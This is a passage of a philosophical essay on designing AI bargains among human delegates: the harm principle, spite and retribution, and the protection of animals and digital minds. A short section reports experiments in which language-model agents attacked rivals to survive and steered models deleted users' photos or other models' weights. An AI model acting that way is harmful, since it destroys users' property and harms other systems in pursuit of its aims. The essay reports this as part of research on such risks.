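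Feinberg held that conduct cannot wrong someone who has fully consented to it. He also opposed laws that protect people from themselves when their choices are voluntary enough, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein argues that liberals should give up the harm principle, partly because it does not cover some familiar wrongs. Suppose a stranger with a copied key reads in your kitchen while you are at work and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off and may never know, but most liberals would still forbid it.

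Ripstein would replace harm with sovereignty. In *Authority and Coercion*, he takes from Kant the idea that you are free when your choice of purposes is not subject to another person's choice. Someone can violate this freedom by taking away your means, using them without your consent, or making you serve purposes you don't share. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's permission. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival remains free, because freedom in this sense doesn't guarantee success.

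*Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) notes that defenders of the harm principle often use personal sovereignty to settle how the principle applies. Critics conclude that the appeal to harm is then unnecessary. But sovereignty also depends on a prior view of what belongs to whom, and it is hard to apply to anyone who can't yet choose their own purposes.

### Non-interference as an axiom

Economists have tried to state Mill's idea without listing people's rights. Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, start from the premise that society should not penalize a person after a change that affects nobody else.

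Suppose society ranks outcome u above outcome v. A change then makes A worse off in both outcomes, or better off in both, and leaves B's welfare unchanged. If A still prefers u to v, the non-interference principle forbids society to start ranking v above u, though society may become indifferent between them.

In this example, A loses five units of welfare in u and one in v, perhaps through carelessness:

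| | A's welfare | B's welfare | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u before the loss | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| v before the loss | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| u after the loss | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| v after the loss | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 |

A prefers u both before and after the loss. If society adds up welfare, or multiplies it as the Nash solution does when the fallback is zero, it favours u before the loss and v afterwards. A therefore suffers twice, once from the loss and again from society's switch to v. A rule that gives priority to the worst off, and breaks ties by the welfare of the next worst off, chooses u both times.

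The full principle is too strong. *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) proves that any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies both this principle and the weak Pareto principle must be dictatorial, meaning that it always follows one person's strict preferences. A non-dictatorial ranking that meets the other conditions must therefore sometimes overrule people who truthfully say that nobody else is affected.

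Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2013), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, restrict the principle to losses. This version is consistent, but combined with standard conditions of efficiency and equal treatment, it requires society to give priority to the worst off, much as Rawls proposed. That is surprising because the principle does not mention equality. The result depends on this restriction, since they note that a different one leads to Nash-type rankings.

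None of this separates protection from meddling, because the principle applies only when B's welfare stays the same. If B's welfare includes his feelings about A's religion, it changes whenever A prays, and the principle no longer protects A. Leaving those feelings out protects A, but only because someone has already decided that they don't count.

We can't tell protective concern from meddling by looking only at welfare numbers. Chang recounts an example of Sen's in which a government can help a poor person either by giving him some of a rich person's money or by letting him torture the rich person for pleasure. Each person's welfare is the same under both policies, so a rule based only on welfare must treat the policies alike.

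Saari and Petron look at rankings instead, and would suspend a right whenever someone else's ranking shows a strong objection to its use. They read Mill as saying that an action that creates victims is not private, and they would pay more attention to the victims' rights. Their example of smoking in restaurants supports this, since non-smokers had good reason to object.

But a man who coughs in the smoke and a man who thinks smoking is sinful can rank the outcomes identically, and the proposal then treats both as victims. A hungry child or a caged hen may have no ranking at all, and is protected only if someone else objects strongly enough. Saari and Petron suggest that a refined version might compare how many people each choice affects. That would help a family with one bigoted neighbour but not one with many such neighbours.

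### Four tests on five cases

A better test would have to depend on why someone objects or on whom the conduct affects. The four candidates below each state when an objection counts as protective. In them, "she" is the person or animal whose treatment is in question.

- Separate victim: the conduct sets back interests of hers that she would have even if the objector did not care.
- Her own good: the objector wants what is good for her as she sees it, and would want something different if her view changed.
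- Informed consent: the objection depends on her not having agreed, so the objector would drop it if she understood the situation and freely consented.
- More than distress: some harm remains after we set aside the objector's own distress and frustrated wishes.

Ripstein's view suggests a fifth test, which asks whether the conduct makes her subject to someone else's choice.

In each of the following cases, an outsider objects:

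- Two parents leave their six-year-old daughter alone for days with little food.
- A farmer keeps hens in cages too small for them to turn around.
- A family quietly practises its religion at home.
- Two adults, after long thought and with full knowledge of the risk, agree to fight until one of them is dead.
- A woman whose parents taught her that wives must obey lets her husband make every decision, and says she is content.

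| Case | Separate victim | Her own good | Informed consent | More than distress | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected child | Protective | Mostly protective | No answer | Protective | Unclear |
| Caged hens | Protective, if hens have interests | Protective, if aversions count as a view | No answer | Protective, if hens can suffer | Meddling |
| Family's religion | Meddling | Meddling | Meddling | Meddling | Meddling |
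| Fight to the death | Protective | Meddling | Meddling | Protective | Disputed |
| Obedient wife | Disputed | Meddling | Meddling, if her consent is informed and free | Disputed | Protective |

The victim and distress tests agree in every case considered. They could differ over an ancient forest. Felling the trees may do harm beyond anyone's distress, even though a forest has no interests of its own.

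The tests agree about the family's religion only if the outsider merely dislikes it. If he believes that the family will suffer in hell, by his own beliefs there are victims and the harm goes far beyond his distress. Cederborg's rule, which counts any concern for a person's well-being, would also count his wish. The other tests still treat him as a meddler, because the family has chosen its faith and disagrees with him about what is good for it. A designer using the victim test must therefore decide whether to apply it to the objector's beliefs or to the facts. Using his beliefs helps any persecutor whose theology says that the people he persecutes would otherwise come to harm, but using the facts requires someone to decide whether the theology is true.

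The consent test has the opposite weakness. It respects the family's choice but can't be applied to a six-year-old, who can't give informed consent to anything. Her own view of her good may not help much, since she wants food but might happily never go to school. Mill dealt with this by limiting his principle to adults. He thought the state should compel parents to have their children educated, and complained that people treat a man's children as if they were literally part of him. But he also excluded whole societies that he considered immature, and was willing to let despots rule them for their own improvement, which shows why an exception for those who can't judge for themselves needs tight limits.

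One could ask what a hen would consent to if she understood her situation. This is hard to answer without working out what is good for hens, so the consent test turns back into the victim test. Ripstein's test counts the vegan's concern as meddling because hens do not choose purposes in the way Kantian freedom requires. Children eventually will, but all young children are subject to someone's choices, so the test doesn't easily pick out the neglected ones.

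In the fight, one person's death is a severe harm, but by Feinberg's rule about consent it wrongs nobody. The writer Irving Kristol used such gladiatorial contests to challenge liberals, who agree that they should be illegal but struggle to say why. Ripstein answers that each fighter authorizes his own death and so makes himself a mere thing, like someone who sells himself into slavery. Mill rejected slavery contracts too, because they use one free choice to give up all later ones. The comparison with slavery is doubtful, since a fighter pursues his own purpose throughout and hopes to survive. Few people would call a climber on a very dangerous mountain a slave, though she does much the same as the fighter.

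The sovereignty test is more persuasive in the case of the obedient wife. If her husband could at any time forbid her to work or see her sister, she lacks independence even if he never does so. The results of the other tests depend on how we describe her. She sees nothing wrong with her life, but she may have interests in education and independence that her upbringing taught her not to value.

Mill considered a similar case, polygamy among the Mormons. He thought it violated the principle of liberty and put half the community in chains. But he pointed out that the wives had entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, in a world where all women were taught to think marriage essential. He concluded that outsiders could send missionaries but should not use force, as long as the wives did not ask for help and anyone could leave.

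Mill's answer allows an objection to be protective without giving the objector power over the outcome. A bargain that followed it would guarantee the wife contact with outsiders and a way to leave, and let her decide the rest. That seems right for most such cases, but it helps much less when someone's upbringing has ensured that she will never ask for help, as with the willing slaves in Nozick's thought experiment.

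### Combining the tests

The tests about consent and her own good protect adults from outsiders who think they know better, but do little for those who cannot speak for themselves. The tests about victims and distress protect this second group better, but leave adults more exposed to meddling. A designer could use consent for anyone able to form and express a considered view of their own good, and look for a victim in every other case. Objections to neglecting the child and caging the hens would then count as protective, while objections to the religion and the fight would count as meddling.

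The obedient wife's case would depend on whether her upbringing left her able to consent. Upbringing can't disqualify consent in general, because everyone has one, and the religious family learned its faith from somebody too. A narrower rule would disqualify her consent only if the people who taught her to obey hid the alternatives from her or stood to gain from her obedience. That is reasonable, but hostile neighbours could use it against any religion that teaches children to respect their parents.

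People with bad motives can also report real harm. Suppose a man reports the neglectful parents only because they are immigrants and he wants them deported. He does not care what the child wants, and her consent would make no difference to him, so he fails two of the tests. But the child is still hungry, and if nobody else had noticed, a designer who discounted his objection because of his motive would leave her worse off.

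It would be better to give the child's interests weight directly, regardless of who objects. In the earlier two-party example, B's share grew with the strength of B's objection, even when A was beating a child. If the child had a delegate, A would face the same resistance however much B cared, even if B had never heard of her, and B would gain no extra resources by caring. B's concern would then matter mainly as evidence that there is a victim. This removes much of the need to classify people's preferences, but somebody still has to decide who gets a delegate.

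### What idealization can settle

Better information would resolve some of these disputes. If the man across the road wants the family to abandon its faith only because he fears for their souls, he may drop the objection if he learns there is no hell. People who care about animals may come to agree on how much a caged hen suffers. Self-knowledge would also help, as in Arbital's example of the man who learned that his ban on green shoes came from bitterness.

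It's less clear what idealization would do for the obedient wife. The AI could start from her present values and add information, and she might still choose obedience for reasons she finds convincing. Or it could ask what she would want if her parents had taught her something else. That might remove the effects of a bad upbringing, but it also replaces many of the experiences that made her who she is. The two methods could give opposite verdicts, and either verdict could fairly be described as her informed consent.

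Idealized parties may also agree on every fact about the hens, or about artificial minds, and still disagree about whether their suffering matters. The facts might not settle what counts as harm either. Even if there is no hell, a believer might think a life without true worship is worse, just as a liberal thinks a life of contented obedience is worse. Both think the person is missing something valuable, even though she doesn't want it.

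Mill thought that the public is fairly reliable about duties to other people, because it is then judging its own interests, but much less reliable about how individuals should run their own lives. This is a strong argument against letting today's majorities interfere with people for their own good. It is weaker against delegates who know all the facts, because their remaining disagreements may not come from error.

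The procedure then needs a rule for who decides whether an objection is protective. If any delegate can decide, Cederborg's fanatics will declare that heresy harms everyone, much as the temperance campaigner did with drink. If all delegates must agree, one farmer who denies that hens matter can block their protection. An intermediate threshold can still fail in either way. Suppose that, after reflection, 15% of delegates think hens can be victims and another 15% think heretics harm their neighbours. A threshold of 10% would protect the hens but also admit the case against the heretics, while a threshold of 20% would do neither. Yudkowsky's idea that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about doesn't separate the two groups either, since both want to prevent what they regard as harm.

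## How common are spite and envy, and would they survive reflection?

A rule for telling protection from meddling matters less if hardly anyone wants other people to be worse off. Four kinds of hostility are easy to confuse, and reflection may affect each of them differently:

- Envy is a dislike of having less than someone else. A nurse resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job, and would be content if they earned the same.
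- Spite, as defined earlier, doesn't depend on who is ahead. The nurse would still want her colleague's pay cut if her own were higher.
- Retribution is a wish that wrongdoers suffer for what they did. A man wants the drunk driver who killed his daughter to suffer, even if this prevents no other deaths.
- Tactical hostility serves some further purpose. A grocer cuts prices to ruin a rival, but would happily leave him alone if he moved to another town.

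The Center on Long-Term Risk counts retribution as a form of spite when someone wants the suffering for its own sake. Retribution needs separate treatment here because it is much more common than other forms of spite, and people who want it usually regard it as justice.

### What envy and spite do to a bargain

Economists often model envy with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, give the version for two people, in which person i's utility is

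Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ is person i's payoff and xⱼ is the other person's. The number α measures how much i minds having less than j, and β measures how much i minds having more.

Suppose A and B again divide one unit of resources and get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them half, and A's envy doesn't change that, because A has nothing to envy when the shares are equal. Envy matters if the parties start from unequal positions. If B can get 0.2 without a deal and A can get nothing, two self-interested parties settle on 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If A is envious, with α at 0.5 or more, they settle on half each, however strong A's envy is.

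Spite has no such stopping point. In the earlier example, where B lost k for every unit A spent, B's share kept rising towards the whole unit as k grew. If both parties are spiteful, each losing k for every unit the other gets, they again split the unit equally, but each values the deal at only (1 − k)/2. At k = 1, they would be just as satisfied if both got nothing.

### Paying to destroy

Experiments can measure hostility by letting people destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into anonymous groups of four. They placed bets for ten rounds, but two players in each group got larger stakes and an extra gift, simply because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end, the favoured players had about £11 each and the others about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' money, at prices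 from 2p to 25p per pound destroyed.

In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of the players burned other players' money, although they could not gain any money by doing so. The average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to stop nearly all the burning, but it did not.

Envy could explain much of this. In the two-person Fehr-Schmidt model, a poorer player will pay c pounds to destroy one pound of a richer player's money if α, the strength of the poorer player's envy, is greater than c/(1 − c). At a price of 2p this requires hardly any envy, while at 25p α must be above a third. Most players burned the richest person's money at least as heavily as anyone else's. Fairness mattered too, since the disadvantaged players considered whether others had won their money by betting or received it as a gift. The favoured players seem to have burned money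 partly because they expected to lose their own.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove these motives in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. Partners had the same expected income, so there was no inequality to correct. When partners could see what the other had done, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. When chance also destroyed a random amount, which helped hide what students had done, they destroyed money in 39.4%.

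Abbink and Sadrieh put this down to a pleasure in being nasty, though they allowed that some students might have been striking first because they expected an attack. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) found a similar effect when players met only once and had to pay to destroy the other player's money. They destroyed more when chance might have wiped it out anyway.

Staněk and his co-authors designed their experiment to separate the motives. Each of 300 students could destroy half of a partner's money at no cost. The students also said what they would do if they knew that their partner had destroyed theirs, and what they would do if they knew the partner had not. In a further decision, they could destroy the money of a richer partner who could not destroy any. The researchers then sorted the students into types based on their choices.

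| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner did not | Burns a richer, inactive partner's money | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

The other 2% gave inconsistent answers. Only about five people fit the spiteful type, and some of them may only have wanted to end up with more than the other person. Because burning was free, even faint spite should have shown up. The experiment also did not reproduce the effect of hiding who did the burning, although it had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as one reported in earlier work.

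This is good evidence that few students want to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat people they already hate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's notes on human spite similarly distinguish an unconditional wish to do others serious harm, which is rare, from a wish to harm members of a rival group, which is more widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides.

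*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies with 24,086 participants in total. People destroyed someone else's money in about 30% of cases. The rate was 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost. In games like those above, people destroyed less when it cost them something and more when the victim was an outsider. The 30% covers every motive, including revenge, so it is not an estimate of how many people are spiteful.

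The same analysis suggests two corrections to the figure of 1.7%, in opposite directions. Staněk and his co-authors put the same people through several conditions, and experiments that do this tend to find less destruction. They also asked people what they would do in each possible case, and experiments that do this tend to find more.

### Punishing generous people

In a public goods game, players can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. If players can also pay to fine each other, they usually fine those who contribute little. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on such games with 16 groups around the world. Some groups fined generous players as heavily as stingy ones, and in a few places this cancelled out the increase in cooperation that fines otherwise bring.

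The differences between places were large. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate, while many in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to penalize people more generous than themselves. Herrmann and his co-authors found more of this antisocial punishment where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Democracy predicted it less well, since China scores badly on political freedom but had fairly little antisocial punishment, according to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*.

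A player who pays to fine a generous player need not be acting from spite. They may be taking revenge for an earlier fine, or may resent being made to look stingy. Karakostas and colleagues left games with a single round of punishment out of their analysis because someone who fines an average contributor might be hostile, or might hope to get a larger contribution next time.

### Surveys on eternal punishment

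Wanting to see people tormented is far more extreme than destroying a stranger's pocket money. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues asked 3,082 adults in six countries about torment directly, and analysed the responses of the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answers. They counted someone as endorsing extreme punishment only if the person agreed with one of the statements below, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

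| Statement, paraphrased | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell does not exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Many respondents contradicted themselves, the samples were not representative, and the wording may have changed in translation. Respondents also face no consequences for agreeing with a cruel statement in an online survey, and few of them would necessarily create a hell if they could. But the rates of agreement are too high to dismiss, and religion alone can't explain them, since most people in China and the UK are atheists or agnostics.

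Sadism doesn't explain them either. People who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on a sadism questionnaire, but the correlation was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The correlations with fanatical attitudes were slightly stronger, at 0.26 to 0.37.

Many more people believe in hell than want to create one. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports a survey in which nearly 57% of American adults called hell a literal place of eternal punishment. Earls (2021) describes another in which 26% said that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation, and people under 50 were more likely to agree than older people. Most of these believers leave judgement to God. Althaus and colleagues expect that most would see a man-made hell as blasphemy, and know of no serious theologian who has called for one.

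Most respondents would also punish far fewer people than Cederborg's fanatics, who want to torment all heretics. When asked what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, a quarter of respondents said 7% or more. Seven percent of humanity is still hundreds of millions of people. A random-dictator baseline would also give delegates with such wishes influence far beyond their numbers.

### Why reflection might remove hostility

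If the experiments are right, much hostility depends on what people expect from others. Nearly half of the students in the 2025 experiment would burn a partner's money only if the partner burned theirs. Better information would help a student who wrongly expected an attack, but it would not by itself help two students who correctly expected attacks from each other, since each would be retaliating against the other. Two delegates who knew that neither wanted to strike first could still agree not to.

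Tactical hostility should also fade when people have better ways to get what they want. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no wish to make anyone suffer forever. Such people could in principle be open to reflection, compromise and moral trade. Their delegates might still make threats, but would have no reason to carry them out once the bargaining was over.

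Envy is harder to predict. Some of it comes from real need, and great wealth would remove that envy. But wealth can't raise everyone's rank, because only one house on a street can be the largest. In a comment on his essay, Althaus agrees that contests over status could become more common as scarcity declines. He also expects people to disagree more about ultimate values once they no longer have to argue about jobs and prices. Many people already regard their envy as a fault, far more than regard their sense of justice as one, and an envious person might decide on reflection that rank is not worth caring about.

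People may also misunderstand why they want revenge. A review by Jackson and colleagues, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, found that people often say they take revenge to deter future harm. But when they decide how severely to punish, they care more about whether the punishment fits the offence than whether it deters. In economic games, they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

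Suppose the father of the girl killed by the drunk driver says he wants a harsh sentence to deter others, then learns that it will deter nobody. He might give up the wish, as Yudkowsky's Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve. Or he might say that he had wanted justice all along and talked about deterrence only because it sounded more respectable. Both responses correct a mistake about his own motives, but only the first removes the wish to see the driver suffer.

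Learning where vengefulness comes from might not remove it either. If it evolved because it deterred attackers, it may now lead people to take revenge even when doing so can't deter anyone. Some people would see this as a reason to distrust the feeling. Others might keep it, just as most parents would want to keep loving their children after learning why that love evolved.

### Why retribution might survive

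Althaus and colleagues doubt that idealization would change fanatics much. What fanatics most deeply want often seems to be vindication of their beliefs, not to find out whether those beliefs are true. Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to compromise. If he also thinks that revising a revealed truth is heresy, he will deny that learning more should change his mind.

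Althaus and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined ruler of a theocracy who gets a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities, so an AI that serves his interests might spare him this by changing the world to fit his beliefs. This is a serious worry about an AI that serves the ruler personally. It is less serious for a delegate, which has to represent what he would want if he knew the truth but doesn't have to put him through the pain of learning it.

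The outcome for fanatics therefore depends on how the AI extrapolates. If it supplies the facts and works out what each person would then believe, someone who supports persecution only because he trusts a mistaken account of history may stop supporting it. If it takes only steps he would approve of, he may reject the first one and keep supporting persecution. The second method could also protect the views of many people who aren't fanatics. Althaus and colleagues cite surveys in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence, and 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if science contradicted it.

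A desire for retribution could survive even the first method, because it need not involve any factual error. Two people can agree on everything a murderer did, why he did it and what punishment would achieve, and still disagree about whether he deserves to suffer. Learning more may lead someone to want fewer people punished, for example by showing that some are innocent, without changing their view of what the guilty deserve.

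Religious thinkers have reflected on eternal punishment for centuries and still disagree. Some Christians came to believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the souls of the damned cease to exist. But Thomas Aquinas, who thought carefully about such questions, wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". This disagreement is evidence against the idea that a few hours of clear thinking would make everyone merciful. It doesn't show what either side would believe after ideal reflection, because both worked with limited information and from within a tradition.

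### How much the evidence can show

No experiment can give people full information and unlimited time to think, so the available evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from studies with other aims. In one, Zizzo and Oswald encouraged players to practise before making their final choices. In about half of the sessions, they also explained aloud that nobody could make money by destroying other people's money. Among players who seemed to understand the game, this explanation reduced the share who burned others' money from 67% to 58%, but raised the average loss from 46% of earnings to 58%. Confusion about the rules therefore doesn't explain the burning. However, the explanation corrected only one possible mistake, and players learned nothing from it about their own motives or what the others intended.

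The survey question about creating hell also tested, in a small way, what happens to a preference when a belief changes, because it asked respondents to suppose that hell does not exist. A believer who wanted only to respect God's judgement would then have no reason to create one, so respondents who still wanted a hell seem to value the punishment itself. But briefly imagining that a belief is false is very different from discovering that it is, and losing a faith might change much else about a person.

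The differences between cities in the punishment games are more encouraging, because they suggest that hostility depends a good deal on local norms and trust in institutions. But someone who became vengeful by growing up under weak laws may still endorse his vengefulness as an adult. As with the obedient wife in the previous section, whether reflection removes it depends on whether the AI keeps his present values and adds information, or asks what he would want if he had grown up elsewhere.

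Reflection would probably remove most tactical hostility and much envy. Indiscriminate spite seems rare to begin with. Retribution is the main concern, because it is common, its holders usually endorse it, and correcting their factual beliefs may not be enough to change it. A designer who wants to keep retribution out of a bargain can't rely on extrapolation alone. They may need a separate step like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, though even that might miss a punisher who sincerely feels no malice.

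### Spite in AI systems

AI systems could be spiteful too. Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training might produce spite:

- Spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that a system will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they are more likely to give in to its demands.
- Spite can raise a system's score. If developers keep only the best performer in a group, hurting the other systems is as useful as doing well.
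- A system can learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it does him no good.
- A system can apply a useful lesson too widely, as people may do when they take revenge that deters nobody.

Harsh punishment might also persist because training never triggers it. Suppose a group of systems learns to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no system ever betrays another, the punishment never happens, so nothing in training pushes it to become milder.

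Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring systems on their own results instead of their rank, rewarding them for helping others, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that this would work on a system whose other goals had gone wrong. A less spiteful system might also get worse deals from hostile ones, although the Center expects this effect to be small.

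Tests for spite have to distinguish it from reasonable punishment. In one game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a language model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. Doing so would suggest retribution or a wish to enforce fair play. A test for spite would need a partner who had been generous.

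Language models have attacked each other in some experiments, but for tactical reasons rather than out of spite. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one example, the attacking agent wrote that taking the other's energy might be its only way to survive. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. There were probably only a few trials, since the percentages are all multiples of a sixth.

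*The Pain Axis* (2026) comes closer to testing for harm without a purpose. Its experiments added a pattern associated with pain to language models' internal activity, then gave the models a choice between a destructive act and doing nothing. Without an added pattern, the models never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). With the pain pattern, they deleted the photos 75% of the time and the weights 58% of the time. With a random pattern, the rates were 13% and 21%, respectively.

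The steered models' behavior looks more like general destructiveness than spite. They chose to delete their own weights as often as the user's photos, and they never chose to send the user a false answer instead of an accurate one. A system that wanted to frustrate the user would have had good reason to lie.

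## Suffering and artificial minds inside another party's share

A party can use its own domain to create minds that suffer. Suppose one owner, a historian, simulates a medieval famine in such detail that the simulated peasants really feel hunger, and another owner builds artificial servants and beats them for fun. Neither has crossed a border or taken anyone else's resources. The peasants and servants did not exist when the delegates made their bargain, so nobody negotiated for them.

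The historian wishes nobody harm, so the rarity of spite doesn't protect anyone from her. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes several ways a civilization could cause vast suffering without wanting to. People who love nature might spread wildlife to other planets, though many wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy life. A superintelligence might run huge numbers of internal programs that can suffer. Non-humans are also more vulnerable than people because digital minds are easy to copy, wild animals reproduce without help, and it is harder to tell whether either is in pain.

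### The "selfish bastards" scenario

Arbital's page on CEV imagines a project whose backers are outnumbered by what Yudkowsky calls "selfish bastards", who make up 90% of humanity. Even after ideal reflection, these people want rights for themselves but would let people create artificial people and hurt them, and a better method of extrapolation would not change this. They would also gain so much from ruling as personal "God-Emperors" that their gain would outweigh a strong minority objection, even in the parliamentary version of CEV.

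The backers would normally have good reasons to share control with everyone, but Yudkowsky argues that these reasons fail here:

- Fairness to the 90% conflicts with fairness to the artificial people.
- The backers would not be betraying supporters, because the 90% never supported the project.
- They can't defer to the majority as wiser, because by their own reflective values it isn't.
- They can't rely on the parliament, because they would lose.

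His answer is the three-stage check described earlier, in which the contributors can reject the result. That helps the artificial people only if the contributors care about them.

Separate domains would not help much either. If each person got an equal share, the 90% would own nine-tenths of the future and could do there what they would otherwise have voted for. The other 10% could keep their own domains free of cruelty, but this would not help victims elsewhere.

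Moret thinks the way people treat farmed animals is evidence that human volitions might neglect non-humans even after reflection. That evidence is weaker if people tolerate factory farming mainly because they want cheap meat, which a superintelligence could supply without animals. But artificial people could still suffer if the majority gained nothing from cruelty but was indifferent to their suffering, and treating them humanely took slightly more resources.

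### A minimum standard for every domain

The most direct protection is a rule that forbids every owner from making minds suffer. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that a policy most people could accept would include limits on the mass production of misery. They reason that humanity can flourish without creating extremely bad lives, and that according to many moral views it is very important to avoid creating them, even if doing so leaves humans somewhat worse off.

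In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), the same two writers tentatively suggest more specific rules:

- Nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. A contented digital actor may play a character in pain, unless the performance creates an inner character who really suffers.
- Creators should not make minds that will probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.
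- If an AI system can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. Consent may still not be enough, because a creator can engineer it.

The rule about entertainment would stop the owner who beats his servants, but the historian could say that her simulation is research. The rule about misery covers both cases. It would also have protected OldSteve, whom Bob's advocate designed to welcome a life of suffering.

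Forethought points out that people could design digital beings that never complain and truly enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad, and none of this settles what to do about them. Forbidding such servitude would reopen the dispute about the obedient wife, so a standard that covers only severe suffering has a better chance of acceptance. Human ideas of mistreatment may also be a poor guide to very different minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls some of Bostrom and Shulman's points too anthropomorphic and compares their list of propositions to a declaration of human rights adapted to new circumstances.

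In Yudkowsky's scenario, 90% of the delegates would vote against any such standard, so the designer would have to impose it before the bargaining started. The majority could fairly complain that the designer had overruled its values. But the designer can't avoid deciding who counts, because leaving the artificial people unprotected is also a decision about that.

### Delegates for animals and created minds

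Moret would include every sentient being in the extrapolation. He asks us to imagine a version of CEV that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only men. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as those included cared about them on reflection. They might care a great deal, but few of us would rely on that when we could include everyone. Moret argues that CEV puts animals and digital minds in the same position, and at greater risk, because people generally care less about other species than about one another.

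Yudkowsky gives three main reasons for extrapolating only living humans:

- We may be wrong that animals matter. If we are right, our extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway.
- Animals' extrapolated volitions might be alien. They could outvote humans and choose a world where they rule over other suffering animals.
- Living humans are an obvious group to agree on, because they can support or oppose the project. Animals can't protest if the designers leave them out.

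He notices that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, so the argument depends mostly on the third.

Moret replies that a non-negligible chance of sentience is reason enough to include a being. If some animals had violent preferences, their potential victims would be included too, and would have very strong preferences against suffering. His best reply, to the third reason, is that CEV includes infants and members of uncontacted tribes, who can't protest either, because Yudkowsky thinks it would be unkind to ignore powerless people. Moret thinks it would be unkind to ignore powerless animals too. Yudkowsky adds that relatives might take offence if the designers excluded infants, but that is a reason based on avoiding a quarrel rather than on the infants' own good. Yudkowsky's boundary may be a sensible political compromise, but that doesn't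 make it safe for the beings it excludes.

Minds that don't exist yet need different treatment. In Moret's scheme, the AI acts on the volitions of the beings that exist now, includes any new beings once they exist, and then decides again. Moret rejects serving whoever would exist after the AI acts, because the AI could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wishes, satisfy them, and neglect everyone else. Under his scheme, he expects existing beings to foresee this result and refuse to create those minds.

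This safeguard works when everyone decides together which minds to create, but not when each owner decides alone. Suppose a hundred parties have one vote each, and one of them creates 900 minds that share its values. If every mind gets a vote, that party's side has 901 of the 1,000 votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. But if an owner's victims had to share his single vote, they would have very little power to stop him.

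A delegate is also of little use without a protective disagreement point. Suppose an owner gets 100 units of value from mistreating a servant and 99 from treating him humanely. If the owner can do as he likes when talks fail, the servant's delegate has to offer the owner something worth at least one unit. The servant owns nothing, so the abuse continues, however terrible it is for the servant.

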